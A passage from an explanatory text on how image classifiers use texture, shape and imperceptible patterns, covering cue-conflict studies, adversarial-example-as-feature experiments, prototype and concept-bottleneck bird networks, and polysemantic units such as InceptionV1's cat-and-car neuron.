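Geirhos and colleagues think training on photographs leads to this because local detail is enough for the task. They point to BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of a picture and cannot learn how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. If such small patches allow that much accuracy, learning whole outlines has limited benefit.

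The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The BagNet's score dropped to 10.0%, while the full ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape share on the cue-conflict pictures from 22% to 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training pictures.

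### How training changes the balance

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. In one test, they used large letters made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the "shape" and the small one as the "texture". AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their architecture does not make shape harder to learn.

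They found one cause in a routine step of training. To get more variety out of the same photographs, researchers usually train on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a dog shows fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then added further changes one after another:

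| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape share | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

This is roughly what we would expect from the sparrow calculation. Blur and noise make fine texture a less reliable cue during training, so the network relies less on texture and more on the remaining cues. The loss of accuracy suggests that texture had been useful for sorting ImageNet photographs, but the loss may be avoidable. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted pictures together, then a little longer on ordinary ones, and it was slightly more accurate than the standard network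 (76.7% against 76.1%).

Later models give more shape answers. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its network, then the largest of its kind, matched the human balance of shape and texture better than any before it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that give written answers to questions about pictures. Most gave between 53% and 74% shape answers when they had to pick from a list. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave about 60%. The increase can't be attributed to size alone, because these models also differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and training data.

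Gavrikov and colleagues could also move one model's shape share between 49% and 72% by rewording the question, without much effect on its accuracy. The model must therefore have both shape and texture information available, and the wording affects which one determines the answer. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues had found that the later layers of older networks contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. A low shape share is thus poor evidence that a network has no shape detectors.

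A network can reach the human range without being large. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually sharpened, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. One version reached a shape share of 90%, compared with 34% for the same network trained on ordinary pictures. Another reached only 70% but was slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained one (65.0% against 63.0%). Most of the effect came from the contrast schedule, which gave 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone.

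### Removing one cue at a time

All of these shares come from pictures in which two cues compete. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this measures the wrong thing. A network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape because the texture is more conspicuous, but still recognise objects well in ordinary photographs without texture.

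They also criticise the pictures. The "texture" in them includes colour and pieces of contour, so an answer that matches the texture may have depended on something else. The texture also covers both the background and the object, which gives it more area than the shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) had already found that shape answers increased in every model tested as the background texture became fainter, which supports the point about area. The people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

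Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contour of an ear. For texture they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and for colour they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph, and they chose from written category names. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

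| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but lost most of it when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 result may have reflected this reliance rather than a bias towards texture.

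I would be cautious about comparing the columns, because the treatments differ in strength.

By the team's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Comparing people with networks is safer, since both saw the same pictures. Smoothing reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. So this network depends more than people do on both texture and local shape.

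How much a network relies on texture, colour and shape also depends on the subject of the pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour harmed performance the most in the majority of collections. With aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture harmed performance much more than it did with everyday photographs, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

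Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the 2018 pictures. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20%, so the share doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, people's answers scored 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. Some of the 95.9% may therefore reflect textures that people could not make out. Kim and colleagues also say that Burgert's method does not fully account for low-level texture.

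It remains true that on the cue-conflict pictures, networks with standard ImageNet training mostly give the texture's category, while people mostly give the shape's. But this texture bias is not inherent to convolutional networks, because training the same architecture on different pictures can reverse it. The networks also use shape, since ResNet-50 loses much of its accuracy when the local shapes in a picture are broken up. The evidence supports the narrower claim that networks with standard training depend more on small-scale detail than people do.

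That detail can count as texture or as local shape, depending partly on how the terms are defined. The streaks that unit E detects are a texture, but each streak is also a short contour, and together they follow a curve. Either smoothing or shuffling the picture could switch the unit off. These experiments can't show what any single unit does, because only the network's final answers were scored. Later work on bird networks scored colour, texture and shape for individual detectors.

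### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks can use patterns that people don't see at all, as well as combinations of colour, texture and outline that people can see but have no name for. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice but large enough to alter a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often affect something that helps to predict the category. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as faults in the network.

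They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if it still agrees with the label, on average, after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

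The outline of a beak would probably pass this second test, because a change too small to see can't erase it. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might pass only the first. Ordinary training does not distinguish between these two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

To show that such faint patterns exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a photograph of, for example, a dog and changed its pixels very slightly until an ordinarily trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although people still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

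In one version, the new label was random, so the visible content of a picture barely helped predict it. In the other, the new label followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The second version is the harder test because a network that learned only from what people can see would call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet pictures |
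|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so random guessing would score about 10%. The new network scored 43.7% even though every training label looked wrong. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see. They add that while a network relies on these patterns, people can't expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to them and faithful to the network. That seems right for a complete explanation, but a description of one detector that responds to something visible could still be accurate.

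The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to check the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports several successful replications, including two by researchers who were sceptical at first, and no failed ones.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-label version. The alterations might add faint traces of ordinary visible features, such as a slight tint, and the new network could learn from those. Goh trained a simple classifier using only features that small changes cannot overturn, and it reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, so visible features explain at least part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so that version's 43.7% is the better evidence.

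The main objection came from the other sceptic. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they changed one network's answer while ten other networks kept giving the right one. These alterations almost never worked on a newly trained network: 0.8% of them did, compared with 52.1% of ordinary ones. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds:

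| Alterations used in training | Normal pictures, correct labels | Normal pictures, labels shifted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Specific to one network | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The bottom row is what one would expect if the alterations carried no useful information. The new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels and learned little else. With ordinary alterations, it learned from both the visible content and the alterations. How much it learned from each depends on how one limits the size of the alterations, and under a different limit Nakkiran got 33.2% and 27.3%.

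In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, not that all do. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support, since they expected only alterations that carry a real pattern to affect other networks trained on the same kind of data. This is convincing, because Nakkiran's experiment also reproduces the effect for ordinary alterations, though it does show that the original paper's title is too sweeping. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and calls the examples that don't come from useful patterns "adversarial bugs".

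Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. Nakkiran argues that, under this definition, every dataset has useful features that small changes can overturn, so saying that a particular dataset has them is uninformative. This is because the definition counts any function as a feature, which is also why "hooked beak or wire fence" was a single feature for unit A. The experiment doesn't depend on the definition, but it also doesn't show how many separate patterns there are or whether any one unit tracks them.

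Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the invisible patterns are. They made one set of pictures that kept mainly the patterns an ordinary classifier uses, and a second that kept mainly those used by a classifier trained to resist small alterations. They then trained networks on each set with labels and by three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the second set gave at least 79% of the performance of the original pictures with every method. The first set did well with labels but fell to 31% in the worst case.

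Li and colleagues call the invisible patterns shortcuts that work for one kind of training. The comparison may be slightly biased against these patterns, since the team extracted both sets from classifiers trained with labels. Even if the patterns are shortcuts, a classifier trained with labels can still base its answers on them.

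## 2019 to 2024: what networks trained on bird photographs learned

Bird photographs are useful for studying single detectors because birdwatchers have already written down the features that separate similar species. Most of this work uses one collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which supplied the Duke University network's 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each picture comes with the positions of 15 body parts and yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes, sorted into 28 groups such as belly colour. According to the technical report *CUB 200 2011*, the species list came from an online field guide and the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

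*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists some of the attributes, including "hooked seabird beak", "striped breast" and "brown underparts". The last two come close to what unit E, the streak detector, responds to, but neither includes the curve, and no listed attribute describes the whole combination.

A single paid online worker labelled each picture, so the labels are less expert than the vocabulary. Caltech also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet. A network first trained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on some of the test pictures, which may slightly inflate its accuracy.

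### Comparing a bird with stored patches

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Duke network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). The network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of birds in the training photographs.

The team cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. An ordinary image network, already trained on ImageNet, turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid with, for example, 128 numbers at each position. A *prototype* is also a list of 128 numbers, and each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. In the space where each of the 128 units is an axis, a prototype is a point. Its detector responds more strongly the closer the picture's activations are to that point.

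Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers, pulls some position in each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all positions away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage moves each prototype to the nearest position in any training photograph of its species, so that it corresponds to a real patch people can look at. The third adjusts only the weights that turn similarities into votes.

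The similarity between a picture and a prototype p is

$$g_p(z) = \max_{\tilde{z}} \log\left(\frac{\lVert \tilde{z} - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \tilde{z} - p \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where z̃ runs over the 49 positions, the double bars give the distance between two lists of numbers, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Only the best-matching position counts.

In one of the team's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. If ε is ignored, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.020 and 0.31.

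The network then multiplies each similarity score by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. The weights start at 1 for the prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species, and the third stage of training moves the negative weights towards zero. A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored head of that species and 4.392 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two prototypes alone would add 10.891 to the species' total.

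The team shows where a picture matches a prototype by enlarging the grid of 49 similarities to the size of the picture and displaying it as a heat map. They show the prototype as the patch of its source photograph inside a box drawn around the strongest 5% of the heat map.

Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six networks and compared each with the same network without them:

| Base network | With prototypes | Without |
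|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding together the outputs of three such networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, about as good as some of the best bird classifiers of the time. So a network can classify birds well while basing its answer on similarities to 2,000 stored patches.

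The training labels named only species, so "head" and "wing" are the team's words for the patches. The team checked these words by looking at the image patches closest to each prototype, and reports that they generally show the same thing. One prototype's closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. When a prototype's closest patches came from a mixture of species, they usually showed background, and the team could remove that prototype.

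This is reasonable evidence that the detectors are consistent, but it doesn't show what they detect, because albatross heads resemble each other in colour, texture and shape. The heat map doesn't show this either, only roughly where the match is. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a position in a deep network's grid need not line up with the same place in the picture, and that features in networks such as ResNet-50 can draw on most or all of the image.

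### Alike in what respect?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the voting is simple, the votes depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on people and the network finding the same patches similar for the same reasons.

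Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tested this by altering one visual property at a time. They trained their own ProtoPNet, which reached 78.3%, and made five altered versions of each photograph:

| Property | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shift every colour around the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Blend the picture with its grey version |
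| Contrast | Blend the picture with a uniform grey |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail |
| Shape | Cut the picture into horizontal strips and shift parts of them sideways |

A property's importance is the original similarity minus the similarity after the alteration. The team tuned each alteration to move the network's internal representation of the pictures by the same average distance, so that the five properties could be compared.

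The paper gives the scores for individual prototypes only in charts, but the clay-coloured sparrow's head illustrates the arithmetic. Its similarity was 3.954, at a squared distance of about 0.020. Suppose that shifting the hue increased the distance to 0.050 and distorting the shape increased it to 0.022. The new similarities would be log(1.050/0.050) = 3.04 and log(1.022/0.022) = 3.84. Hue would then have an importance of 0.91 and shape 0.12, so this prototype would depend mainly on the bird's colour.

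Because similarity is calculated with a logarithm, the same increase in distance lowers it less when the match is already poor. Adding 0.03 to the Brewer's sparrow's distance of 0.31 would lower its similarity by only about 0.07. A property's importance therefore depends on the picture as well as the prototype, and Nauta and colleagues also average it over the training pictures for each prototype.

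One of their real prototypes shows red webbed feet. Hue mattered a lot for it and shape mattered little, although a person would probably take it for a detector of webbed feet. When the team looked for close matches among other species, the birds they found all had red feet. Another prototype appears to show a red eye. Hue mattered little for it, and its closest matches from other species had dark and light stripes around the eye, whatever the eye's colour.

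In both cases the first label was wrong, and ordinary words could describe the prototype better. That makes these prototypes poor examples of unnamed features, but they show how easily someone could mistake one detector for another.

The network can also match patches that look different to people. Nauta and colleagues show a pair whose colours differ so much that a person might call them dissimilar, but both patches have a dotted pattern, and texture, contrast and saturation accounted for the match. Conversely, several white pelican prototypes look almost the same to people, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and another on texture. *This Looks Like Those* makes the related criticism that when a network shows a single stored patch for comparison, it is often hard to tell whether the colour or the shape matters. It proposes illustrating each prototypical concept with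 several patches.

Across all 2,000 prototypes, weakening any of the five properties usually lowered the similarity. Some drop is to be expected, because almost any alteration makes a picture less similar to a stored patch that it closely resembles. The drop therefore does not by itself show that most of the detectors combine colour, texture and shape, as unit E does. The differences between prototypes are more informative. The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely, while saturation and contrast had only moderate effects throughout.

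Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing the texture can also change the shape. They altered one property at a time, so they could not test whether a prototype depends on two properties together. They say the average scores did not differ significantly between training and test pictures, but the p-values they print are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

### Making the network predict named attributes first

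Researchers can also name detectors before training rather than after. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave a bird network a narrow layer of 112 units, called the bottleneck, and trained each unit to predict a different attribute from CUB. A final layer then chose the species from those 112 scores alone.

The original labels were noisy, so the team replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

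They trained the two stages in three ways. In the *independent* version, the final layer learned from the true attributes. In the *sequential* version, it learned from the scores of an already trained attribute network. In the *joint* version, both stages trained together, so the species labels could also influence the attribute scores. The standard network below learned only species. They measured its attribute accuracy by training a *linear probe* for each attribute, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from a direction in the network's activations.

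| Training | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard, attributes read with probes | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The standard network was best at naming the species, although the attributes were harder to recover from it. This suggests that a network can recognise birds well without a clean direction for every attribute birdwatchers use. When a probe did recover an attribute, that is weak evidence that the network has a direction for it. The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a probe can get "black wings" right by detecting crows.

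Predicting attributes let Koh and colleagues correct a wrong attribute by hand, which often improved the species prediction. It also helped when backgrounds changed. For training, the researchers pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, using one type of place for each species, and then swapped the places for testing. The joint network identified the species correctly 51.8% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the standard network. Several species share each attribute, so the background was a less reliable cue to an attribute than to a species.

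A unit trained to predict one attribute can also carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two sparrow species both have striped breasts. The attribute's true value is 1 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. But if the network's score is 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other, the final layer can use the difference to tell them apart, even though both scores count as correct predictions of "striped breast".

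*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other attributes from leakage about the answer. The second kind occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where Y is the species, C_i is the true attribute, Ĉ_i is the network's score for it, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate scores for the two kinds.

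*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose attributes were unrelated to the answer. A network with graded attribute scores was still highly accurate, so the scores must have carried other information. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with unrelated attributes.

Rounding does not solve the problem for birds. Saralajew and colleagues point out that after the majority vote, every species has a unique list of attributes, so a network can recognise a species in some other way and then produce the right list. They trained a simple classifier to name the species from a joint network's attribute scores, and it got 69.0% right with graded scores and 68.5% with rounded ones.

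To estimate how much the attributes reveal, the researchers trained classifiers on each picture's original attribute labels, without the picture. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, while their joint network reached 72.6%. The labels contain errors, and a yes-or-no label loses detail that a graded score can legitimately keep, so 37.5% is not a strict limit. But the gap is large enough to need another explanation.

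Another of their comparisons casts doubt on the attribute accuracies in the table above. The majority-vote labels agree with the labels for individual pictures only about 82% of the time, partly because a bird's legs or tail are often out of view. A network that detected only visible attributes would score roughly 82% against the majority vote, allowing for labelling mistakes. Scores near 97% therefore suggest that the network infers attributes that are out of view from other signs of the species.

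Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the picture each attribute score could use. They replaced ResNet-50 with BagNets, the networks restricted to small patches, and measured how well a simple classifier could name the species from the scores:

| Network | Largest patch, in pixels | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No small limit | 95.8% | 72.1% |
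| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the scores carried about as much information about species as the true attributes do. Much of the remaining information had apparently come from outside the patch. The comparison is imperfect because the networks may differ in other ways, and the smallest patches also cut off shapes and patterns that people use.

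Leakage may be useful because a network may need extra information when the list of attributes is incomplete, as it is for CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga argued this earlier, and Saralajew and colleagues agree. A unit like E could help separate two sparrows, and if the bottleneck has no place for the streaks it detects, the network can learn to pass that information through "striped breast" instead. The "striped breast" unit would then have a human name and high accuracy but also carry information that the name doesn't describe.

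### Checking learned features against field marks

Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, let a network learn its own features and then compared them with the marks that birdwatchers use. The network, a ResNet-34 trained on CUB, reached about 82% accuracy. They studied five species that people often confuse, two waxwings and three sparrows. For each species they took two to four distinguishing features from All About Birds, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide, such as the white-throated sparrow's white throat patch and the yellow spot near its eye.

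The researchers hired an annotator to paint over each visible field mark in 60 photographs per species, 300 in all. This gave them a set of pixels for every mark, much as Network Dissection had for every word.

For the network's side of the comparison, the team started with an existing method that traces an answer back through one unit at a time and produces a heat map of the pixels that contributed through that unit. With about 8,000 units, this gives far too many maps for a person to study, so the team kept the 300 units that contributed most and compressed their maps into ten per photograph. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a small set of maps that approximately reproduce the originals when added together in different amounts.

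The team then grouped maps from different photographs of the same species. Because a bird may face either way, they compared each map with the heat maps of the 300 units rather than by position in the picture, and put maps that resembled the heat maps of the same units in one group. A group is therefore closer to a direction than to a single unit, although it is based on contributions to the answer rather than activations.

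The score was again intersection over union. For each field mark in a photograph, Kondapaneni and colleagues took the map that matched it best. The ten compressed maps had the second-highest average of the methods tested. The full set of 300 scored higher, as expected with thirty times as many chances of a match. The ten most important single units scored much lower because they tended to highlight the same part of the bird.

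For a given species, one or two groups matched the field marks well. These marks included the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing, the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing and the black head stripes of the white-throated sparrow. The network had learned some of the features that birdwatchers use, although nobody had labelled them in training.

Other features had different boundaries from the marks people identified. The annotator painted the two white stripes on the Bohemian waxwing's wing as one mark, but the network's maps separated them. In the white-crowned sparrow, one group covered both the orange bill and the black-striped crown, which the guide lists as separate marks.

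Both differences lower the overlap even when the network has detected every relevant pixel. If the two wing stripes are equally large, a map that covers one of them exactly scores 0.5. If the crown has four times the area of the bill, a map that covers both exactly scores 0.8 for the crown and 0.2 for the bill.

The group might combine a bill detector and a crown detector, or it might track a single pattern, not listed in the guide, that covers the front of the head. The bill and crown always occur together on an adult white-crowned sparrow, so a network trained to name the species gains little by separating them. Pictures of a white-crowned sparrow with a grey bill, or of another bird with the sparrow's crown, would help distinguish these possibilities.

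Some groups matched none of the painted marks. The team went back to All About Birds and found descriptions that fitted a few of these groups. One group for the white-throated sparrow seemed to highlight its white wing bars, which the guide mentions but the annotator had not painted. For an unmatched cedar waxwing group, the best fit was a description of the birds perching at the tips of thin branches to reach fruit. If the group does track branches, the network is using the bird's surroundings. These descriptions are suggestions to test, because a search through a long guide is likely to turn up some sentence that fits.

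The paper describes the remaining groups only as less interpretable. A group could be hard to interpret because it mixes several features, tracks one unnamed feature, or is an artifact of the compression. The study does not distinguish between these cases. It also covers only five species, although Caltech's *Less is More* project page lists ten more in an updated version of the collection.

### The supposed wing neuron

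A match between a unit and a field mark shows that the two occur together. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) often infer too much from this. Their example is a neuron in a bird classifier that is said to represent wings because it fires when wings are present. They ask in what sense the neuron represented wings if switching it off barely changes the network's answers for birds with different wings.

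They give several reasons to doubt that networks learn human concepts by accident. People share concepts partly because they need to talk to each other, and a classifier has no such need. A simple task may also have shortcuts that make abstract concepts unnecessary. Dropout, a common training technique, also randomly switches units off so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

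The last point also weakens the wing example, because dropout encourages the kind of backup that causes the hydra effect. The ProtoPNet that Nauta and colleagues trained contained 63 pairs of identical prototypes. If one of a pair were deleted, the network could still make the same comparison, and how much the answer changed would depend on the votes.

Freiesleben and König also rely on earlier studies for the claim that removing such a neuron changes little, and did not test a bird classifier themselves. The place-recognition network became much worse at recognising ski resorts without four of its labelled units, which is evidence against that claim. But their main point stands, because a unit can predict the presence of a wing feature without responding to the wing.

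Saralajew and colleagues found detectors that behave like this. In the BagNet-33 version of their attribute network, every score comes from one small patch of the picture, so they checked whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. After training on majority-vote labels, it was for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The network was mostly using the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head is a good guide to the species, and the majority-vote labels give every bird of a species the same attributes. After training on labels for individual pictures, the patch was in the right place for 59% of head attributes and 46% of body attributes, although tails and legs remained below 10%.

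The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that an attribute refers to. Scores in the BagNet network run from −1 to 1. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' attributes by only 0.135. A score for wing colour can therefore be accurate across thousands of photographs yet barely change when the wing is blurred.

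The team ran the same test on a *concept embedding model*, which gives each attribute a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The network evidently used something in the blurred region that the score did not reflect.

Switching the unit off would support the label "wing" only if it made the network confuse species that differ mainly in their wings and had much less effect on species that differ mainly in their bills. A general drop in accuracy would not be enough. If nothing changed, researchers would need to switch off likely backup units too. They would also need to repeat the test on photographs with the wings blurred. If switching the unit off still had the same effect, the unit must be getting its information from something other than the wings.

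## 2020 to 2023: the cat-and-car neuron and the superposition explanation

Unit A in the imaginary bird network fires for both hooked beaks and wire fences. InceptionV1, a real network, has a similar unit, 4e:55, which responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A 2017 article on feature visualization used this unit as an example and concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* credits that article with popularising the idea of such mixtures.

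Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the unit and suggested an explanation, which they called superposition, for why a network might mix cats with cars. It became the standard account of polysemantic units.

### Clean detectors and how they connect

After thousands of hours studying individual units in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical unit responds to something people can understand, although it may take a while to work out what. Besides the curve detectors, they described units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which probably help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In a later layer, they found a unit that responds to dogs' heads whichever way the dog is facing.

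They also studied *circuits*, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them. In the circuit behind the dog-head unit, one set of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. The two sets suppress each other over three layers, and then both feed into units that respond to heads facing either way. So a unit can respond to pictures that look different and still have a single function.

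The researchers also set the curve detectors' weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. Nobody had a comparable account of how unit 4e:55 worked.

### The argument that cats and cars share nothing

As the bell pepper example showed, a single computed picture can blend the different things that activate a unit. The 2017 article avoided this by computing several pictures for the unit at once and penalizing similarity between them. Some showed animal faces and others showed car bodies. Olah and colleagues later concluded from the computed pictures that the unit responds to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to its furry legs and to shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

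This is better evidence than a row of photographs, which can mislead by coincidence, as the clocks did for the curve detector. If 4e:55 responded to one property that cats and cars share, we might expect the computed pictures to show mainly that property, rather than whiskers in one and bodywork in another.

But the penalty favors differences, so it will produce varied pictures for any unit that still responds when the picture changes somewhat. For unit E, the streak detector, it might produce one picture resembling a sparrow's flank and another resembling a clump of bent reeds. A person then has to judge whether the pictures have anything in common, and someone with no word for the streaks could easily miss them. It would help to show the network pictures that contain a property cats and cars might share, but no cat or car. Researchers re-examined 4e:55 in 2026, along with the car circuit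 described below.

Mixed units make circuits much harder to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if two units with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Units that respond to a theme

Visual differences are an even weaker guide in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. In 2021, OpenAI described a unit in CLIP that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, either drawn or in costume. A photograph of a spider and the printed word share almost no colour, texture or shape, but both are obviously related to spiders.

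Another unit, which the team called the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". By making it fire, the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Other units respond to art styles, or to signs that someone has digitally altered a picture.

The team found most units in one version of CLIP easy to interpret. They relied on computed pictures and the example images each unit responded to most strongly, so they may have missed weaker responses to other things. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco unit and suspected that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated form.

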